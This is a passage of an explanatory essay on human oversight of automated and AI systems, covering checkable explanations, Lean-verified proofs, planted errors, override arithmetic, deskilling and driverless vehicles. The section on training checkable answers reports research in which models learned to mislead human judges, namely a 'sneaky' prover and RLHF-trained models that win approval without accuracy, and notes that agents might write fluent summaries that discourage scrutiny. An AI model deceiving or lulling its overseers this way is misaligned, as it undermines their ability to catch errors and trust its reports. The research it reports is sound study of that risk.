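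On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, 50 squares by 50, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the path. People can solve a small maze quickly, so the path saves little work, but following a drawn path across a large maze is much easier than finding one. When the researchers gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), it helped no more than having no explanation. The list contained the same evidence as the drawing but took more effort to check.

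Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. If each participant saw three wrong suggestions, as the design implies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7 per cent on the acceptance rate. The actual limit is somewhat higher because answers from the same person are not independent.

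*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues from results like these that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Whether it accurately describes the system's reasoning is largely irrelevant, because a judge cannot tell whether a risk score is right from a faithful account of how the program reached it.

Fok and Weld classified 29 combinations of study and task. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they either did no better together than the better of the two did alone, or did equally well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and five successes are not many.

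The maze also shows that a check may work for only some answers. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, but another path might still lead to the exit. Certifying algorithms avoid this problem by supplying evidence for a "no" as well as a "yes".

A later experiment with language models fits the argument. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer against its source, and they can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject.

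### Making people think first

Even a good explanation is useless to someone who does not read it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. The approach comes from medicine, where it includes checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

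Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to ask for it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The researchers first analysed these three forcing designs as one group, which gave the results below. They then compared the three with each other and found no significant differences.

| How people worked | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI system was wrong |
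|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42% | 49% |
| With immediate advice | 56% | 8% |
| With cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate on meals the system got wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing also made almost no difference to the overall success rate. The figures imply that, when the system was right, people succeeded about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and about 67 per cent with forcing. The system was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss nearly cancelled the large gain on the meals it got wrong.

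Whether forcing improves overall accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. If these rough figures held for other systems, forcing would reduce accuracy whenever the system was wrong less than about 21 per cent of the time. It could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did far more harm than following right advice prevented. The loss of accuracy when the advice was right is small enough to be partly chance, but the calculation shows why a procedure that reduces overreliance may not improve decisions. Forming a view first did not help physicians in the heart-sound study, which is another reason for caution.

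Participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs under which they best resisted wrong advice. Those who enjoyed demanding mental work gained more on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least helpful to the people least inclined to check. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, notes that excessive disruption adds to mental load and can lower performance.

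### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a nudge, which people are free to ignore. The researchers' earlier trial had found that wrong AI advice lowered physicians' diagnostic scores. In the new trial, 72 physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

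Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal based on how confident three language models were in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the signal was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100 per cent, and green at 100 per cent. A recommendation marked red looked less reliable than usual but could still be right.

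Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half as much as wrong advice lowered physicians' scores in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different participants and versions of ChatGPT. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points on the three cases with errors.

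Unlike cognitive forcing, the signal gave physicians new evidence about the case in front of them. It worked more like the confidence figure in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, because it showed where p was high. The same physicians saw both the signal and the general accuracy figure, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

The signal may also be less useful outside the trial. The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations before the three models, including GPT-5.1, evaluated them. A model may easily detect a planted mistake but still approve one it would have made itself. Models from different companies can also share mistakes if they were trained on similar material. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty failed for a similar reason. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would be a harder test.

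### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematics now has a much stronger check. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It roughly states that waves that can focus very sharply for a moment are much less concentrated at a typical moment. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version in the formal language Lean the next day. It later published both.

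Formal proofs used to take far longer. The mathematician Thomas Hales and his collaborators worked from 2003 to 2014 on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. When a model can do this work in a day, certificates become practical for more than a few famous theorems.

In Lean, the author writes the theorem as a precise statement and the proof as a series of steps that derive it by fixed rules from Lean's axioms (its basic assumptions) and earlier results. If a small program called the kernel accepts every step, the theorem follows from those axioms. For errors in reasoning, d is close to 1, and k is mostly computer time.

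People still have to make sure that the kernel checked what they think it checked. Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and carry on, and it lets them add assumptions. A program can search for both. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files for ten other results from OpenAI contained no unfinished steps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

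No program can fully settle whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone translating it into Lean forgets to require the second number to be prime. The theorem is then trivial, because any even number n above 2 is the sum of 2, which is prime, and n − 2. Lean's kernel would rightly accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture. As noze observes, a translation mistake of this kind produces a theorem that is "true and off target", with no visible failure.

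A reader of the local smoothing theorem has to confirm that the statement covers every dimension, measures the size of a wave in the standard way and applies to the full range of cases in Sogge's conjecture. The reader also has to understand each new definition the statement depends on. This takes expertise, but much less work than following the proof. The reader can also test the formal statement by deriving known results from it, since a statement that is accidentally too weak probably won't imply them.

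The people who first posed a problem may be the experts best placed to judge a statement. On the same day, OpenAI also published, with a Lean proof, a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic problems. 杨 reports that OpenAI invited three specialists to lead the work of verifying and explaining the result. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) likewise stresses that people need to examine what a machine-checked proof states.

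A proof can also cover less than the paper that accompanies it. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the overall shape of a sphere but not its standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The papers also state that there are infinitely many, which does not follow from the existence of one.

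A certificate also doesn't give its readers understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of OpenAI's papers dwells on routine preparation and buries the main idea in its fourth section, and that the Lean proof did not help him understand it. He could be certain the theorem was true without knowing why. Mathematicians need to know why a result is true to extend it, and perhaps to notice when the next formal statement is slightly wrong.

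Software engineers can use the same method to prove that a payment program follows its specification. Someone must then judge whether the specification treats refunds properly. Medical diagnoses and hiring decisions are much harder to certify, because no formal statement defines what makes them right.

### Training models to write answers that people can check

Where no formal proof is possible, developers can at least train models to make their answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for writing solutions that the verifier would accept, which had to be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. They then retrained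 the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

Over successive rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions. But training the larger model only to get the right answer led people to make nearly twice as many mistakes when they judged its solutions. The model trained to be checkable, however, solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same training can produce better deception.

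The method needs ground truth, because the researchers had to know which solutions were right to assign rewards. Many developers rely on human approval instead, which can make checking harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. Training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 points for computer programs.

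Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could get worse with AI agents. A tired user approves a plan because its summary is fluent. If the developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on it, the agent learns to write smoother summaries that are easier to skim, and users examine them even less. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers reward approval without separately measuring whether users looked at what they approved.

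### Planted errors

Airport security staff look for weapons that almost never appear, which makes it hard to stay alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

Many airports therefore use threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who reports it sees a message that it was fictional, and one who misses it is notified of the miss. Screeners see threats much more often than real ones occur, get feedback on each, and have a reason to keep looking. Supervisors also learn how many of the fictional threats each screener catches.

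A fictional gun does not make the X-ray machine less reliable, because the machine's job is to show what is in the bag and the software soon reveals the deception. The screener therefore has no reason to trust the machine less. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would destroy trust, but she was concerned with making reliable equipment fail.

AI agents are closer to the case that worried Bainbridge. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. An employer could respond to a missed canary with a break, a change of task or more training. But the planted errors look like the agent's own, so users who find many may start to reject good work. The employer could reduce this risk by promptly telling users which errors were planted, and would have to remove any missed ones before anybody acted on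 them.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a milder approach, exposing operators to failures during training. Twenty-four people used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Those who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, though still not all of it. Practice with failures therefore gave people a stronger motive to check.

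Planted errors also make it possible to measure d, which ordinary records do not. Suppose an employer plants 20 errors in a large batch of outputs, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with six real ones. The reviewer's chance of catching an error is about 75 per cent, so the batch probably contained about eight real errors, two of which the reviewer missed. With only 20 planted errors, the true chance could plausibly be from 51 to 91 per cent. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. An obvious canary would make a careless reviewer look reliable, and silent errors are the hardest to imitate because nobody yet knows what they look like.

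### How the Army and the Navy ran similar machines

An employer's orders, training and staffing influence how people check a machine, even when the machine stays the same. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air defence systems. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify threats. They can fire on a person's order, or automatically unless a person intervenes.

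Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot crews in combat, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said that the crews' training relied on rote drills and gave them little practice in judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person had formal authority over the attack, but confirmed it on the basis of the machine's wrong identification.

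The Navy gave people more to do by having several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. These arrangements kept the crew engaged in the sense that they handled the evidence themselves.

They did not guarantee a good decision. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew expected an attack. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

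Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the machine and the Navy as biased towards people. In signal detection terms, the two services encouraged different response criteria, but neither approach ensured that crews could tell a hostile aircraft from a harmless one. The comparison is only suggestive because it rests on a few disasters in different wars and does not count the errors that crews caught. But the Vincennes crew failed even though their system already had the right information, so more human involvement is not enough if people under stress cannot take in what the machine shows them.

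### Better feedback, and its limits

The psychologist Donald Norman argued in *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990) that critics should blame poor feedback rather than too much automation. He asked readers to imagine two airline captains, one of whom hands control to an autopilot and the other to a first officer. Neither captain is flying now, but if the aircraft begins to pull to one side, the first officer will probably mention having to steer harder and harder to keep it straight. An autopilot of that period would correct for the pull without giving a comparable warning.

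Norman had in mind a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control. The crew would have had more time to respond if the autopilot had reported how much it was compensating. The Royal Majesty also fits his argument. Its GPS receiver detected the loss of satellite signals but indicated it with only a one-second chirp and a few small letters.

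This kind of feedback can both raise d and lower k, without requiring extra vigilance when all is well. It works only if the machine has detected something unusual. An autopilot can measure how far it has moved the controls, but a program that calculates a risk score may have nothing to indicate that a particular score is wrong. Norman recognised that constant commentary would be a nuisance, so designers also have to decide what deserves the operator's attention. A machine that could do this well might need to be more sophisticated than the one it replaced.

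Mitchell and colleagues agree that better displays and records would help users of AI agents, but argue that no display can cure exhaustion or correct a productivity target that punishes careful reading. They sort their proposals into six groups:

| Group | Example | What it is meant to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The agent asks what evidence would change the user's mind before a risky step | Thought about the decision |
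| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together, after automatic checks | The cost of checking |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer watches for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Early warning of lost engagement |
| Training and exercises | Users learn which errors to expect and how to test claims against outside evidence | The chance of catching an error |
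| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Attention |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the output | The motive to look |

Some of these proposals conflict. Frequent questions slow users down, and users may start to click through them too. Presenting work in batches interrupts users less often but gives them more to examine at once. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, and point out that breaks, planted errors and later audits do not depend on the user's judgement at the moment of approval. They drew the proposals from earlier research and have not tested the whole set together.

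One of the audits tests whether users can trust the agent's summary of its work. An auditor compares the summary with the raw record of the agent's actions, which the agent did not write to persuade anyone, and can catch a false report even if it is fluent. The audit costs money and will not reveal a bad decision that the agent reported honestly.

Monitoring the reviewers is more doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Monitoring can also make its own measurements unreliable. The programmers who fixed silent defects spent longer on the task than those who missed them, but if an employer rewards long reviews, a reviewer can earn the reward by leaving the window open.

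## Is a human supervisor still useful when the machine is very reliable?

Better displays, planted errors and other aids help supervisors catch more of a machine's mistakes, but supervisors also replace some right answers with wrong ones. As the machine improves, they have fewer errors to fix and more right answers that they could change by mistake. A supervisor who is as careful as ever can therefore go from improving the results to making them worse.

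### When overrides do more harm than good

Suppose a machine gives 10,000 answers and 99 per cent of them are right, which leaves 100 wrong. A supervisor reviews them all, fixes half of the errors, and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the right answers. This corrects 50 errors but introduces 99 new ones, so the number of wrong answers rises from 100 to 149.

The checking inequality misses this, because it counts the effort of a check but assumes that a check never does harm. Keep p for the error rate and d for the share of errors that the supervisor catches and fixes, and let f be the share of right answers that the supervisor wrongly overrides. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if:

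p × d > (1 − p) × f

Dividing both sides by p × f gives the break-even condition:

d ÷ f > (1 − p) ÷ p

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the machine gives for each wrong one, which is 99 if the machine is 99 per cent accurate and 999 if it is 99.9 per cent accurate. The supervisor in the example has a d of 0.5 and an f of 0.01. The ratio d/f is therefore 50, so the supervisor helps only if the machine is less than about 98 per cent accurate.

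| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 10,000 answers | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Errors after supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 250 | 95 | 345 |
| 98% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

When a machine is 99 per cent accurate, a supervisor who fixes half of its errors breaks even, adding as many errors as they remove, if they spoil one in 198 of its right answers. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the limit is one in 1,998. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were far from this standard. They fixed wrong answers at about 2.5 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones, but even with their 85 per cent accurate system, they needed a ratio of 5.7 to break even.

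The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. A radiologist who wrongly overrides a "normal" result may send a healthy patient for another scan, whereas an uncaught error may leave a cancer untreated. If an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the supervisor in the example is worth having at 99 per cent accuracy, because correcting 50 errors outweighs 99 needless scans. At 99.9 per cent, the supervisor is not worth having, because correcting five errors does not outweigh 100 needless scans.

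Supervisors also do not have to review everything. Suppose the machine marks 200 of its 10,000 answers as doubtful, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. A supervisor who reviews only those 200, with the same d and f, fixes 30 errors and spoils one or two right answers. The 30 errors the supervisor misses and the 40 that were never marked remain, so the total falls from 100 to about 71. This is optimistic, since doubtful cases are probably harder for the supervisor too. But a supervisor can still be useful when the machine is very reliable, provided that something directs them to the cases where errors are more likely.

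### People and AI working together

Experiments on combined work mostly match the arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

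The average combines two opposite results. People and the AI system together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same procedure for different tasks. An AI system was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, and people working with the AI were right 69 per cent of the time. On the birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people working with the AI 90 per cent.

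Since the system was equally accurate in both tasks, the break-even ratio was the same, about 2.7. The results differed because people were better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones with bird pictures than with reviews. Participants must have corrected at least 17 of the system's 27 errors in every 100 bird pictures, but changed at least four right answers to wrong ones in every 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. If so, supervisors become less useful when machines become better than them at the task.

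Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI system alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

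AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also differed widely, so the average predicts little about any particular workplace. But almost none of the studies were in the 2024 analysis, which makes the agreement between the two more convincing. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is consistent with Woods's doubts about giving both the same job. This pattern does not establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

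One way to divide the work is to send people only the cases that the machine is likely to get wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online. The tasks included reading long documents, answering expert questions and detecting deception. The model alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for a majority vote among the people.

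The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to use could have got about 78 per cent right. The researchers chose between the answers according to how confident the model and the people were, and got 69.3 per cent right, 0.4 points more than the model alone. The gain was small because the model's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones well enough.

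Xu and colleagues then looked at the questions on which the model was least confident. The model answered 37.7 per cent of these correctly, but people working alone managed only 28.4 per cent, so handing the questions over to them would have lowered accuracy. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from adopting correct suggestions rather than catching wrong ones. The participants were not specialists, and experts might have corrected more of the model's errors.

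### The case for keeping people

People can improve the results of a model that outperforms them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly alone, and working with GPT-4o raised their performance by 24 percentage points on average. The pairs also outperformed GPT-4o alone. The researchers attribute good results to people drawing useful information out of the model, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree. This is a much more active role than that of a supervisor who accepts or rejects a finished answer. However, GPT-4o is well behind current models, and the same people might add less to a better one.

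People can also work in groups with AI models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different kinds of error.

A simple calculation shows the appeal and the limit of this approach. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, each doctor is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If one doctor disagrees with the machine, the machine is right about 92 per cent of the time. If two doctors disagree with it, the machine is still slightly more likely to be right. If three disagree, the doctors are right about 88 per cent of the time.

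A hospital could therefore benefit from letting a panel of three doctors override the machine only when they all agree, although giving one doctor the same power would do harm. If the machine were 99.9 per cent accurate, the panel would need four doctors. These numbers assume that doctors' errors are independent, but an unusual case can mislead all of them, so real panels would need to be larger. A panel is also expensive and would rarely have reason to act.

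Averages can also hide individual supervisors who do better than the machine. *Man and machine* (2026), an article on AI in judicial decisions, cites a study in which some judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations. A court could in principle give only those judges wide freedom to override the algorithm. It would first have to identify them, which is difficult when defendants are detained, because the court then cannot tell whether the prediction was right.

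All of this assumes that the machine stays as accurate as it was when measured. If a hospital buys a new scanner and its AI system is less accurate on the new images, the break-even ratio falls and overrides that used to do harm become useful. An employer might therefore keep a supervisor in case accuracy drops, even if the supervisor adds nothing in an ordinary month. This helps only if the supervisor notices the drop and can still do the work.

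### Ready to take over?

The engineer Mica Endsley doubts that a human supervisor will be ready to take over from a very reliable machine. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), she describes an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more automated and more reliable, the people overseeing it know less about what is happening and become less able to take over by hand. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she connects this to trust, poor monitoring, changes in the feedback people receive, and the difference between processing information actively and passively.

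Monitoring experiments support the part of this claim about attention, but taking over requires more than attention. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over can't prepare this way. Something is probably also wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual, even though lack of practice has reduced it.

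In driving research, people needed about 15 seconds to take back control of a highly automated car, and sometimes as long as 40 seconds to drive it steadily. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds. Even a willing driver who is supposed to step in when something appears in the road may therefore be too late to help.

A pooled analysis published in 2014 tested whether more automation brings this drawback. It covered 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the degrees within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. With more automation, performance improved while the machine worked (an average of 0.51) but worsened when it failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). People were also less aware of the situation (−0.29).

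Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. For example, a machine that highlights a storm on a map leaves the pilot to choose a route, while one that proposes the route does not. The evidence for the harm came from only nine of the experiments and was weaker than the evidence for the benefit.

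This pattern does not always hold. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people recovered less well from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the actions for them. But they understood the situation better, and had a lower workload, when the machine selected among the options. The pooled analysis would suggest the opposite about selecting actions.

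Most of this research used simple tasks, often with students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Crews with more automation were more aware of the situation, and the researchers found no effect on how well they handled failures. Defenders of the lumberjack effect replied that weaknesses in the simulation and its measures limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the study.

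The crews' training may explain the difference. Licensed operators know the plant well and work through procedures together, so they may use the time that automation saves to follow the wider situation. If so, Endsley's conundrum describes a strong tendency that an employer can resist by paying for training. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

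### Do doctors lose their skills?

A supervisor who relies on a machine for years may lose both a skill and the habit of using that skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors measure the quality of the work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

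*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction to 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre.

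The fall is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The main difficulty is that AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

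Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate by leaving doctors tired or short of time. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They might just have changed their habits. A doctor who has become less attentive on days without AI can presumably recover faster than one who no longer recognises an adenoma.

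The examinations done with AI raise a further doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, which is also below the 28.4 per cent that the same centres achieved before they had AI. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time, detection rates would have fallen both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI may have weakened the doctors' unaided work and so made AI look more helpful in earlier trials than it was. Their data are not enough to show which explanation is right.

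A Norwegian trial was better designed for this purpose. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

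| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed clearly from their starting level. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out some loss, but it is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate. The Norwegian doctors also worked without AI continuously in the last phase, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. Doctors who will soon have AI again may have less reason to readjust.

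Other studies are consistent with the Norwegian one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection without AI did not decline over three years at a Japanese centre where half the examination units had AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better, although the study had only six participants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

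On present evidence, a few months or years of help from AI do not reliably damage an experienced endoscopist's skill, but nobody has shown what happens to doctors who have never worked without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at veterans' hospitals that received AI, and fell slightly at the others. An accompanying editorial warned that AI might be a crutch for trainees, hiding a lack of skill until it was taken away. AI may therefore help patients now but later leave them without a doctor skilled enough to act as a safeguard.

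### Where people have already gone

Employers can remove supervisors most safely where the machine can hand off difficult cases or stop. Bainbridge similarly wrote that an industrial plant should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap, but that an aircraft in the air has to keep flying.

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, a program that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Danish researchers tested it on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients and published the results in 2023. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. It also wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, while the radiologists' original reports had missed more than a quarter of them.

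Those results favour the program, but it missed so little because it cleared X-rays cautiously, and it would have taken over only about 8 per cent of them. Even so, ten of the 130 X-rays it cleared, or one in 13, were abnormal, because most of these hospital patients had something wrong with them. Among healthier patients, a much smaller share of the X-rays it cleared would be abnormal.

In breast screening, AI has replaced less of the human work. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading or to a system in which AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the most suspicious to two. Screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. Final results in 2026 showed that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. At least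 one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing the second reader but did not test replacing both.

The US company Waymo has run driverless taxis for the public in Phoenix since 2020, and now operates in several other American cities. Its remote staff can advise a car about a confusing scene, but the car does the driving. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, and reported that the driverless cars had about 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

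Waymo has an interest in the result, and its cars operate only in areas it has selected. The comparison is still strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if nobody had died in those 56.7 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 5.3 deaths per 100 million, four times the human rate. Waymo would need around 230 million miles without a death to bring the limit down to the human rate.

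Removing the driver may be safer than keeping one who only watches. A driver who needs 15 seconds to take control adds little to a car that can brake for itself, and a company that cannot count on a driver has to make the car stop safely on its own.

Aviation is the hardest of these cases. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and eventually having only one pilot on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that either arrangement would be as safe as flying with two pilots. It was concerned that a lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, that a resting pilot woken in an emergency would be groggy, and that pilots would no longer check each other's work. Airlines still fly large passenger aircraft with at least two pilots.

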